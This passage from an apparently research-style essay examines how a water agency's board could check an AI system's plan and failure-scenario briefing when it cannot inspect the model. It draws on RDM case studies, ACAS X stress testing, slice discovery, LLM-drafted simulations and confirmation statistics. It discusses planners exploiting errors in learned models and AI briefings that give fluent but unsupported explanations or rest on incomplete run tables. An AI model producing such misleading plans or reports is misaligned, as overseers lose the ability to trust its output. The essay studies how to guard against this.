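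That compromise reintroduces some of what RDM tries to avoid, but it need not revive disputes over forecasts. The department uses decision scaling, which applies probabilities only after the stress test, so someone who distrusts the climate models can substitute other probabilities without repeating the test.

### No comparison of later results

Most of these accounts describe what analysts found and what participants said soon afterwards. None compares an agency's later performance with that of similar agencies that planned differently. RAND researchers wrote many of the accounts, usually about their own projects. Raucher and Raucher were independent of RAND, but they relied on interviews with participants, and water industry groups commissioned their report to help utilities change how they plan.

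Even the effect on decisions is uncertain. After many years of work in Southern California, Lempert said in the webinar that it was "hard to point to a decision" that agencies would not have made anyway. He made the more modest claim that the methods gave agencies a framework for understanding and explaining their choices. This is a benefit if a good plan would otherwise have lost a public vote, but it would help an agency defend a bad plan just as much.

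Schwarz praised how Southern California came through a recent extreme drought after two decades of investment in storage and water management. This outcome is weak evidence for the stress tests, because much of that investment followed a strategy that Metropolitan adopted in 1996, long before it used RDM, and the region is also rich enough to build what it needs.

Researchers could check whether agencies that had used RDM had fewer shortages for the money they spent than other agencies in the same drought, but a fair comparison would be difficult. Agencies that adopt RDM tend to have good models, skilled staff and outside funding, all of which would help them in a drought anyway. To separate the effects, researchers would have to match agencies on these advantages or offer the method to some at random. They would also have to wait for a drought, and each drought would test only one of the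 thousands of futures in the ensemble.

The Inland Empire agency set goals for 2025, so a cheaper study could now compare its actual rainfall, imports and groundwater with the three conditions in its failure scenario. A sharp rise in costs without those conditions would count against the model. If the conditions never arose and the agency succeeded, researchers would learn almost nothing about the failure scenario.

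### Who vouched for the models

In all the main cases, the people being briefed could consult someone who knew the water system well. The Colorado study used the bureau's own river simulation, and Prairie's job included developing the bureau's planning models. Metropolitan's staff had built their own model. RAND's team built a new simulation for the Inland Empire but designed it to agree with the agency's plans, so managers could compare its results with figures they already used.

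In the webinar, Lempert also described a plan Los Angeles had prepared to meet federal water quality rules in part of the Los Angeles River's watershed, without considering climate change. RAND took the models the city had used to satisfy its regulators and ran them in about a hundred futures. On a graph of storm intensity and the area of land covered by hard surfaces, a line separated most of the futures in which the plan succeeded from those in which it failed. City officials could hardly dismiss the models, since their own plan depended on them. They could also act on the finding by holding on to land for larger projects for another five years before allowing development.

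None of the accounts describes a formal test of these models against events the modelers had not seen. Confidence in the models came from familiarity and from engineers who would probably have noticed if a reservoir filled at the wrong time of year or a pipeline carried more than it could hold. Such knowledge catches many mistakes, but it is less reliable when the experts share an assumption. The Inland Empire's planners, for example, were confident in a plan that left out climate change, and the correction came from outside the agency.

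Outsiders can also challenge the experts in public. At the webinar, an audience member objected that many climate models project more precipitation for California, although the state had not become wetter since about 2000, and suggested that the models might be missing something about Pacific Ocean temperatures. Schwarz replied that the department could change the probabilities without changing the stress test. This works well for rainfall, which the test varies directly over a wide range. It would not correct an error in the simulation of the reservoirs and canals, because every test result depends on that simulation.

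Lempert likes to repeat a Metropolitan planner's reply when asked in public whether the district really believed its climate models: "I'm not sure we believe the models, but we believe in the plan." The planner had reason to believe in the plan, because capturing and recycling water is useful in most climates and the district's staff knew from experience what such projects cost and how much water they produced. The board with a plan from an AI system could likewise believe in any part of the plan that its own engineers have built before. For the rest, including the claim that the region can safely postpone a reservoir, the board would have to believe the model, which nobody on its staff has worked with for 25 years.

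## Trials on machine-learned and machine-built models

Water agencies could consult engineers who knew their models from long use. That is harder when a computer has calculated a system's rules or learned them from data. Since the 2010s, researchers in aviation and computer vision have searched for the conditions under which such systems fail. Some planners now also let language models build the simulation.

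### Searching for near-collisions

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or stay level. Its advice comes from a table calculated by a computer rather than from rules engineers wrote by hand. The table lists the best advice for a huge number of situations and is too large for anyone to read.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team from NASA and several other institutions stress-tested the system's prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. The team received each prototype as a compiled program, so they could see its advice but not its internal state. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

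Such events are so rare that random simulation seldom produces one. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Here the program controls the random events in a simulated encounter, chiefly how the pilots turn, climb and change speed when they are not following advice. Its score is

score = R − d + Σ log p

where R is a fixed bonus for a near-collision, d is the closest distance between the aircraft if they miss each other, and p is the probability of each step. The distance term guides the search toward near-collisions, and the probability term favors likely maneuvers over bizarre ones. The program tries many partial flight histories and spends most of its time extending those that have scored well.

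The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The team started from dangerous positions and then searched for near-collisions, so these figures are not accident rates. In much larger sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near-collisions than TCAS, the system it was to replace. When the search found no near-collision, the team could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

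The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight histories in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because the system deliberately alerts pilots later to avoid needless alarms, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

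Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so following the advice brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems.

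Knowledge of flying also helped the team see where the simulation was wrong. In some near-collisions, a pilot suddenly swerved toward another aircraft. Real pilots would usually have had an earlier traffic alert, which the simulation left out, so the team judged these cases even rarer than the model implied. Other simplifications could hide failures. The simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always followed the advice after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a near-collision caused by a faulty reading or a pilot who ignored the advice.

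### From near-collisions to readable rules

Sorting by hand is slow, and an automatic method has to deal with the order of events. A PRIM box limits single numbers, such as demand or river flow, but a near-collision may depend on whether the aircraft crossed before or after a pilot responded. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, extended the decision tree to handle this. Each split can be a logical statement about the whole encounter, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". The algorithm looks for the statement with the lowest value of

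f = w₁I + w₂N

where I is the Gini impurity of the two groups that the statement creates, N measures the statement's length, and the weights set how much accuracy to give up for brevity. A program can then replace each symbol with an English phrase.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 simulated aircraft encounters, 863 of them near-collisions, with 77 quantities recorded every second. One of the resulting trees had 16 categories, six of them for near-collisions. One of those six contained only two encounters, in which the aircraft kept their distance until one accelerated sharply toward the other just before they passed.

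The trees classified about 96 percent of new encounters correctly, but a rule that never predicted a near-collision would be right 91 percent of the time. The averages Lee and colleagues report imply that the near-collision categories together had coverage of about 84 percent and density of about 73 percent. These figures are close to those of the three-condition box for the renewable energy standard, although the ACAS X rules are more complicated.

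Lee and colleagues measured readability by length, and their statements averaged about five symbols each. But the full description of a category combines up to four statements, and the researchers did not test whether engineers understood the result. They report that their findings informed the development of ACAS X, which an industry standards body accepted as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

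The ACAS X work shows that people can learn useful things about a system whose logic they cannot read. It is weaker support for briefing a water board this way, because the aviation engineers understood the simulated environment around the system and could compare the system with a well-studied predecessor.

### Plans that exploit a learned model

In newer work, the simulation is also machine-learned. A world model is a neural network trained to predict what will happen after each action, and a planning program can use it to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. The search may find a plan that looks good only because the model's predictions about it are wrong.

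*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers ran each search for many rounds and carried out its current plan after every round. If an earlier plan had worked but the final one failed, the search had replaced a good plan with a bad one. In all 82 problems where they could compare the two plans' predicted costs, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

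The test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the search abandoned working plans often enough that the researchers judged the planner needed repair. In the other six, the search abandoned a working plan on at most 8 percent of the problems for which it had found one.

This applies to an AI system that compares thousands of water plans in a simulation it has learned. The more plans it tries, the more chances it has to find one that benefits from errors in the simulation. Scenario discovery on the same simulation would then record many of that plan's failures as successes. The researchers found the bad plans by carrying them out, but a water board cannot test reservoir plans this way.

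### Describing where a trained model errs

Machine learning researchers have their own version of scenario discovery, called slice discovery. Its counterpart to a failure scenario is a slice, a group of inputs that have something in common and on which a trained model makes unusually many mistakes, such as photographs of stop signs in snow.

The main practical difference is that a planning model has named inputs, so a PRIM box can be read directly as ranges of those inputs. A photograph has no column labeled "snow", so many slice discovery algorithms convert each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, then group the images that the model got wrong. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

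Researchers can also check a slice more easily than a failure scenario, because someone can look at a photograph and see whether it contains a stop sign, while whether an outcome is a failure in a planning study depends only on the simulation.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to correct beliefs about where a model fails. Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and, for each set, described the kind of image on which an object detector failed. Each set came from one of two slice discovery algorithms, Domino or PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the detector's mistakes. The researchers then collected images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points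 below its average for that object.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random sample was statistically significant. The researchers could check 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the others matched too few images.

Descriptions that fit the images well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select mistakes. A student who sees 15 foggy photographs that the detector got wrong may blame fog, without seeing the hundreds of foggy photographs that it got right. A water board could make the same error if it saw ten disastrous futures, all of them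 hot, without learning that the plan succeeds in most hot futures.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25 percent of the slices. For 30 percent, they gave three different explanations. A failure scenario with numerical limits is less open to interpretation, though people could still disagree about why those limits matter.

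### Telling people where an AI fails

Experimenters can tell people where a model fails instead of leaving them to guess. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online participants, who spotted fake hotel reviews or classified satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control where it failed.

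People who saw both the AI's answers and the warnings did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but not on the satellite images. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the answers. The warnings helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers tended to accept its mistakes, while those who also saw the warning did about as well as people without an AI.

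Participants who saw the warning about reviews with more than three exclamation marks were no more accurate on those reviews than participants who did not see it. The AI was right on only 20 percent of them. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80 percent of the time. People who know that advice is unreliable apparently may not work out what to do instead, even when the arithmetic is simple.

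Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the descriptions. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, only half the participants had correctly described where an AI failed, and those who did made better decisions. The new system found groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model wrote a rule describing each group. Teaching people these rules raised their accuracy by 5.2 percent when they looked for traffic lights in poor images. The training had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, and people did worse when they were shown the system's recommendations without it.

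Two years later, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam result had been disappointing. They defined coverage as in scenario discovery and used an error ratio, e, the number of wrong answers in a group divided by the number of right ones. This ratio corresponds to a density of e ÷ (1 + e), so their cutoff of 0.5 is a density of one third.

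The models' mistakes did contain patterns worth teaching. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo and accounted for 37.6 percent of its mistakes. Only one type passed for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2 percent. If this holds more widely, the failures of better systems will be harder to summarize, because fewer of them will fit a simple pattern. The Inland Empire agency's analysts had a similar problem when they widened their search and could no longer explain the failures with a few conditions.

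Automatic methods had mixed success at recovering the known patterns, so participants in earlier studies may have learned inaccurate ones. Stringham and colleagues also questioned how researchers had scored the lessons. In their own user study, teaching improved people's ability to predict when the language model would fail, but the joint accuracy of person and model did not show this benefit. A person can correctly distrust an answer without knowing the right one. Likewise, a board could learn exactly when its plan would fail and still have no better plan.

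Newer tools let people test a description before relying on it. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests failure groups, which the system then checks statistically. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users define a group in ordinary language and see how the model performs on it, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues recommended. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether individual mistakes belong together. *Divisi* (2025) returns rules that data scientists can edit and explore, much as RDM analysts choose among PRIM boxes.

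### A language model drafts the simulation

Building a simulation is one of the main costs of RDM, so planners have an obvious reason to hand the work to a language model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant. Their procedure has four steps, and a person checks the output of each before going on:

1. The language model turns a description of the problem into a list of variables, equations, goals and uncertainties.
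2. It describes the problem from the point of view of different groups, such as a town and an environmental regulator.
3. It combines these versions into one model.
4. It writes the model as a Python program that analysts can run in the EMA Workbench.

The researchers tried the procedure on two hypothetical problems. One was the Lake Problem, which McPhail and colleagues had used to rank plans. The other was an electricity market in which a wind power company bids against four competitors to sell electricity. They gave the language model a full description of each problem and, in a separate test, a short description of the electricity market that left out many details. They ran each version four times and counted the rounds of correction at each step.

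| Step | Lake, full description | Market, full description | Market, short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts of the model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add points of view | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The numbers are average counts of correction rounds, not individual errors. In one run of the Lake Problem, the program looked for an uncertain input in the list of constants, used the wrong formula for random natural pollution, and searched for the lake's tipping point between the wrong limits, so it got the wrong answer. The market program did not fully accept some bids that the rules required it to accept. A program can still run with faults like these, so a user without suitable tests might see only plausible results.

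After the corrections, the lake programs closely matched the standard published version. However, the test was a favorable one, because the Lake Problem is a well-known benchmark that the language model may have seen in training. The researchers also had a complete description of each problem, so they could tell when a variable was missing.

The short description is closer to what a real agency might supply. The language model's first drafts from it included none of the ten constants or eight deep uncertainties in the answer key. The model could not have included some of these, such as the penalty for delivering less power than promised, until the researchers supplied them. Newer systems probably make fewer programming mistakes than ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, but they will still need facts that only local people know.

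One correction may have made the model worse for planning. In a run with the short description, the language model treated possible long-term shifts in some of the constants as a deep uncertainty. The researchers had this removed because the answer key kept those values fixed. They also chose the Instant version over the slower Thinking version partly because Thinking kept adding components that the description did not mention. Both choices make sense in an experiment that measures agreement with a known answer, but in a real study, an uncertainty that nobody had thought of might be a language model's most useful contribution.

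Pei and colleagues present the procedure as a way to produce a first draft for experts to check and finish. Their results support that use, but not a fully automatic one.

### Choosing the futures and writing the briefing

Language models can also choose the conditions to test. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had them write economic scenarios for the G7 countries and then calculated an investor's losses under each. The instructions mainly determined how severe the scenarios were. When Soleimani removed the suggested severity ranges, one model's recession became 1.6 percentage points milder.

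A repeat run produced different individual scenarios but almost the same overall measures of risk. This consistency mostly shows that the same instructions lead to the same severity, not that the results are accurate. Soleimani recommends that people set the severity and let the language model supply the story and the effects on different industries. Whoever writes the instructions then has the same influence as an RDM analyst who sets the ranges.

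In *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026), a language model drafts scenarios for a simulation of solar power adoption, but it can change only existing inputs, such as grants and loan rates. People inspect the drafts and fix the values before any run. This prevents the language model from inventing impossible inputs, but the scenarios also cannot include anything the simulation's builders left out.

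*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that relying on language models can narrow the models researchers consider to those that follow established norms. That would be a serious fault under deep uncertainty, where the ensemble is meant to include futures that people would not normally expect.

Engineers have found language models useful for choosing tests when an expert supervises them. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) compared two sets of test scenarios on a simulation with about 70 planted faults. An expert's set caught 48 faults, and a set that GPT-4.1 wrote under an expert's supervision caught 47. The result is weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 would perform alone, and both sets missed almost a third of the faults. *PlannerForge* (2026) automates more of this testing for self-driving cars, using language models to create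 or select traffic scenarios and to help adjust the driving software.

*Polyscene* (2026) generates its scenarios with planning software, on the grounds that a language model cannot guarantee that each event in a story could follow from the last. The disadvantages are that someone must first build a formal model of the topic and that the results do not read fluently.

A language model's fluent explanation of a simulation's results can mislead. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of language models in social simulation, notes that such an explanation may describe causes that the simulation does not contain or emphasize patterns that the numbers do not support. For example, a PRIM box might show only that a water plan often fails when demand is high and river flow is low. A language model could explain this by saying that drought drives farmers into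 the cities and raises demand there, even though the simulation has no farmers. The board might then choose to watch migration figures as a signpost. The review recommends limiting what the language model can draw on and checking its claims against the simulation's output.

### No direct test so far

No experiment appears to have tested the water board's situation, at least among preprints, where most AI research first comes out. Such an experiment would give people a plan from an AI system without letting them examine the model behind it, tell some of them the conditions under which the plan fails, and compare their decisions with those of people given a different briefing. Several studies have some of these features.

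| Study | What people judged | Did they learn when it fails? | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, 2017 | Strategies for a fishery | Yes, from scenarios | The same model that supplied the scenarios |
| Cabrera and colleagues | An AI's labels for reviews and images | Yes, from written warnings | The true labels |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 | An AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks | No, but some answered what-if questions | Errors that the researchers had planted |

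In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the most recent of these trials, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the work, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

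People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study does not show that either kind of question is better than none. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted faulty work most often. The students in Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's production experiment also liked the scenarios that made their forecasts worse.

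A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the main finding. In it, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgments than in the control group. Its ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the ranking by raw accuracy, so the codes for right and wrong answers may have been swapped. If so, examining assumptions did help. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either method.

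It is also quite different from a failure scenario, because the what-if questions were about changes to the plan rather than the world, and participants could find mistakes by reading the finished draft.

Other studies measure attitudes. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their trust in a program's plan for a robot that moves balls between rooms, then rated it again after learning whether the plan was correct. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants read short accounts of AI agents failing at tasks and said how serious each failure was and whether they would delegate similar work again. Neither procedure tests whether a list of failure conditions helps people choose a better plan.

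Researchers could adapt the hidden-fishery experiment proposed earlier, using existing materials. Pei and colleagues' lake programs came in faulty and corrected versions, and the standard version of the Lake Problem could serve as the hidden simulation. An AI system would recommend a pollution plan based on each program. If the faulty program put the lake's tipping point too high, its failure scenario would omit some of the conditions that ruin the lake, and the researchers could count how many people still accepted its plan.

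## What a person can check when the model is closed to inspection

Without a direct test, the case for such briefings depends partly on reasoning about which claims in a failure scenario people can verify without understanding the model.

A supply plan is easier to work through than a reservoir plan. Suppose the water agency disinfects its water with sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach that arrives by truck. An AI system has planned how much bleach to store and when to reorder it over the next seven years, and the board cannot follow the simulation behind the plan. According to the briefing, the plan fails only if demand grows by more than 3 percent a year and deliveries run more than 20 days late.

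This claim is about the simulation, but the board will read it as being about the real bleach supply. Anyone who can run the simulation can test what happens in it, but more runs cannot show whether the real supply would behave the same way.

### What 300 runs can show

To test whether the plan fails only when both conditions are met, the agency's engineers draw random values for every input and discard any future that meets both. If demand growth ranges evenly from 0 to 5 percent and delays from 0 to 40 days, a fifth of the futures meet both conditions, so the engineers need about 375 draws to keep 300. They run the plan in those 300 futures, and it doesn't fail in any of them.

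Let p be the true share of futures outside the two conditions in which the simulated plan fails. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate outside the conditions is below about 1 percent. If it were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would find no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate bound when there are no failures, so 3,000 runs without a failure would give 0.1 percent. A single failure would disprove the claim that failures occur only under the conditions, and one failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

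The engineers can check the two conditions without knowing how the simulation works or how the AI system found them. After the system has stated the conditions, the engineers themselves need to choose which futures to test. They also need separate runs on futures that meet the conditions to learn how often the plan fails there.

The bound applies only to the sampled ranges. Sampling delays of up to 40 days provides no information about a 60-day delay. The test also gives all sampled futures equal weight. All 300 runs would miss a cluster of failures that fills 0.3 percent of the space about 41 percent of the time. If that cluster matched ordinary conditions at the agency, the real failure rate could be far above 1 percent.

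### An input the model lacks

Sodium hypochlorite loses strength in storage, and heat speeds up the loss. Suppose the simulation counts liters and treats every liter as full strength. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a heat wave that weakens the stock enough to make the plan fail, whatever happens to demand and deliveries. If the sampled futures are otherwise realistic, the failure rate outside the two conditions is

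0.2 + 0.8p

If p is below 0.01, the real failure rate is between 20 and 21 percent. The engineers made no mistake in their test, but the plan fails at least 20 times as often as their upper bound of 1 percent. With 300,000 runs, they could lower the bound to 0.001 percent, and the real rate would still be at least 20 percent. Widening the input ranges would not help either, because the simulation has no temperature input. If it had one that the AI system kept at a mild value, an engineer might have noticed it on the list of inputs.

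Hodges warned against this kind of test for automatic management systems that contain a bad model. The model satisfies the system's assumptions, so it gives the system the easiest possible test. One such system was DRIVE, a RAND program that scheduled repairs of aircraft parts for the US Air Force. It assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data had shown, but early results from one repair center suggested that its schedules worked. Hodges thought such a system should be judged by how it performs in use. The water agency could similarly try the bleach plan at one treatment plant for a summer, with extra stock nearby, but it cannot try a 30-year reservoir plan this way.

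Hodges added that this was no defense of black boxes, only of "simple, dumb-looking, transparent boxes that do the job".

Part of the briefing may still hold even though the simulation leaves out heat. A chemist could point out that weak bleach can only make a shortage worse, so including heat would not turn any of the plan's simulated failures into successes. The warning that the plan fails under the two conditions therefore still holds, but readers can no longer rely on the claim that it fails only under them.

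This is an argument from a favorable case, like the one from the JANUS combat simulation. According to Hodges, the conclusion of such an argument has to follow from the model's assumptions, the assumptions have to bound the real situation on one side, and any differences between them and reality have to strengthen the conclusion. Analysts can establish this last point by varying the model's inputs only if unknown input values are the model's only fault. In the bleach example, the simulation might also leave out the agency's ability to borrow from a neighboring utility. It would then be too pessimistic, and some of the failures it simulates might not happen in reality.

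### Why a good match is not proof

The agency wants to establish that its simulation has no such gaps. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system, because people can demonstrate that a statement is true only within a closed system, where nothing outside the premises can affect the result.

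In their example, a person promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains, but when it rains the person is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Groundwater models are incomplete in the same way. Modelers know the rock's properties at only a few points, often measure them at a much smaller scale than the model uses, and need further assumptions to interpret the measurements.

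Matching past observations does not prove a model right. The person in the example might be home revising on a sunny day, so finding them at home does not show that it is raining. Several models can fit the same records, and two errors in one model can cancel each other out. A bleach simulation that overstates both the strength of the stock and the amount the plants use each day could match ten mild years and go wrong in the first hot summer. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that something is wrong, though it does not always show what.

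Oreskes and colleagues call a successful match "confirmation". The degree of confirmation grows with the number and variety of observations. They accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis about nature, so their argument gives no special reason to reject a model because an AI system built it. But it does mean that the board should ask which observations support the model, and whether any resemble the conditions that worry the board.

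### Opacity and reliability

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know every element of it that matters to justifying the result. The opacity is "essential" if human limits make such knowledge impossible. By this standard, most simulations are essentially opaque even to the people who wrote them, because nobody can follow so many calculations. The agency's engineers understand their simulation less than RAND's programmers understood theirs, but only in degree. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity in general comes in degrees.

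People also rely on opaque processes outside computing. According to a 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, people have no access to many of the workings of their own brains, though they can follow the inputs and outputs. A board that trusts its chief engineer's judgment cannot inspect it step by step, but it can question the engineer and review past decisions.

Julian Newman regards opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering, and argues that well-designed programs consist of modules that make errors easier to find and correct. Durán and Formanek (2018) reply to him in *Grounds for Trust* that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so some opacity remains. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people involved. If so, training the engineers better would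 not remove it.

Newman's advice would still help the agency. If the AI system put bleach storage in a separate module, a chemist could read that module alone and might notice that it leaves out temperature.

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps, as long as the process that produced them is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

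- verification and validation of the software and its results
- robustness analysis
- a history of successful or unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

At the agencies that used RDM, local engineers had worked with the simulations long enough to vouch for them. A simulation that an AI system wrote last week has no history of use, and no local engineer knows it that well. The AI system may have an excellent record, but probably on tasks where errors show up quickly, such as predicting next month's bleach orders. That record would be weak evidence that it can model a reservoir 30 years from now.

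### Three levels of access

How much people can check depends on whether they can run the model, have only a table of its stored runs, or have only a briefing from a machine that also chose the input ranges and searched for the failures.

| What people want to check | They can run the model | They have only the stored runs | They have only the machine's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the simulated plan fails inside and outside the stated conditions | Yes, with new futures | Yes, but only in those runs | No |
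| Whether other conditions describe the failures better | Yes | Yes, by repeating the search | No |
| What happens beyond the original ranges | Yes, if the program accepts the values | No | No |
| Whether the ranges include events the agency remembers | Yes | Yes | Only if the briefing lists the ranges |
| Whether the model omits something important | Not from runs alone | Not from runs alone | Not from the briefing alone |

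People with a table of stored runs can recalculate coverage and density, run PRIM again and remove futures they consider impossible. But they cannot repeat the 300-run test on that table if the AI system used the same runs to find its conditions. The system may have chosen conditions that cover every failure in the table, so it would be no surprise to find none outside them.

They also have to trust that the table is complete. If the plan failed in 12 futures outside the conditions and someone deleted those rows, the remaining table would still support the briefing. The board can reduce this risk by drawing up 300 futures of its own and asking whoever controls the model to run them. It can then test the briefing against the results, provided the operator reports them honestly.

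Humphreys distinguishes a "hybrid" situation, in which people work with science done partly by machines, from an "automated" one without people. The water board moves toward the automated situation when the machine also picks the ranges, runs the search and writes the briefing. The choice of ranges or competing plans can change the conclusion, and a reader of the briefing cannot see whether the machine chose them well.

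A convincing explanation is no substitute for inspecting the model. Hodges proposed, half in jest, that researchers could prepare briefing charts with blanks for the numbers and hire a 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. They would discard every set of charts they could not plausibly explain and present the rest. Hodges thought this was close to how modelers checked combat simulations, since they kept changing a model until its output looked reasonable. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any set of numbers, so researchers who used one would discard very few charts.

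Board members with only a briefing can still check its claims about the world, such as whether deliveries have ever slipped by 20 days or whether a supplier named in the plan has signed a contract. According to Hodges, a program manager at RAND defended a study that used TAC-SAGE, another combat model, on the grounds that the analysts had either justified each conclusion independently of the model or left it out of the report. This stricter rule would protect the water board from most modeling errors, but it would also exclude any finding that only the model could supply, and such findings might be why the agency wanted a model.

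The AI system already has the program and the runs, so the agency may be able to get both by requiring them in its contract. This costs little compared with building a model. But the supplier might refuse if the program contains trade secrets or runs only on the supplier's computers.

### When several models agree

An agency can also commission a second model and see whether it gives the same answer. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a result is more credible if models with different simplifications all lead to it. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than something true about the world.

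How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the board thinks the bleach plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of three models gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three find the plan safe, the probability that it is safe rises to

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98 percent

If the models always make the same errors, the probability is 80 percent, the same as with one model. Most real cases probably fall between these two cases. Three simulations that all count liters and ignore heat would agree about the bleach and all be wrong. AI systems trained on much the same textbooks and programs may well share such gaps, even if different companies built them.

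Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement. If one model predicts a shortage and another does not, at least one is wrong, and the engineers can look for the reason. They might find that only one model includes storage temperature. Oreskes and colleagues recommend using models to challenge existing ideas rather than to confirm them.

A second model of similar detail could cost about as much as the first, and the agency needs someone who can explain why the two differ. Without such a person, the board may choose the model whose results it prefers.

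### Checks that draw on outside knowledge

A quicker precaution is to have people who did not design the plan set the ranges. Truck drivers and purchasing staff may remember a strike that delayed deliveries by two months. Asking them takes a few days, plus the time to rerun the simulation. This protects against ranges that are too narrow, but the people asked can set ranges only for inputs the model includes.

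Replaying past events can reveal a missing input. The engineers enter an earlier summer's demand, deliveries and ordering rules, then compare the simulated stock with the agency's records. If the real plants ran short in a heat wave and the simulated ones did not, the model is missing something. The replay requires good records, and it would not reveal the fault if the agency has never had a hot summer.

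Hydrology models have done poorly on such tests. Oreskes and colleagues describe "post-audits", in which researchers return to a model years later to check its predictions. In a review of five post-audits, none of the models had predicted accurately. Konikow and colleagues found that models that matched past data well often predicted later conditions very poorly. Some of the modelers had misunderstood the system, and others had failed to anticipate a change in it. In several cases, they had fitted the model to a record too short to cover the range of natural conditions.

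Modelers often fit a model to one part of their records and test it on the rest. When the test goes badly, they usually adjust the model again, so the test data become part of the fitting. An AI system may also have used the agency's entire record to build its simulation. The agency should therefore withhold the records of some unusual years before the work begins, although this leaves the system with less data.

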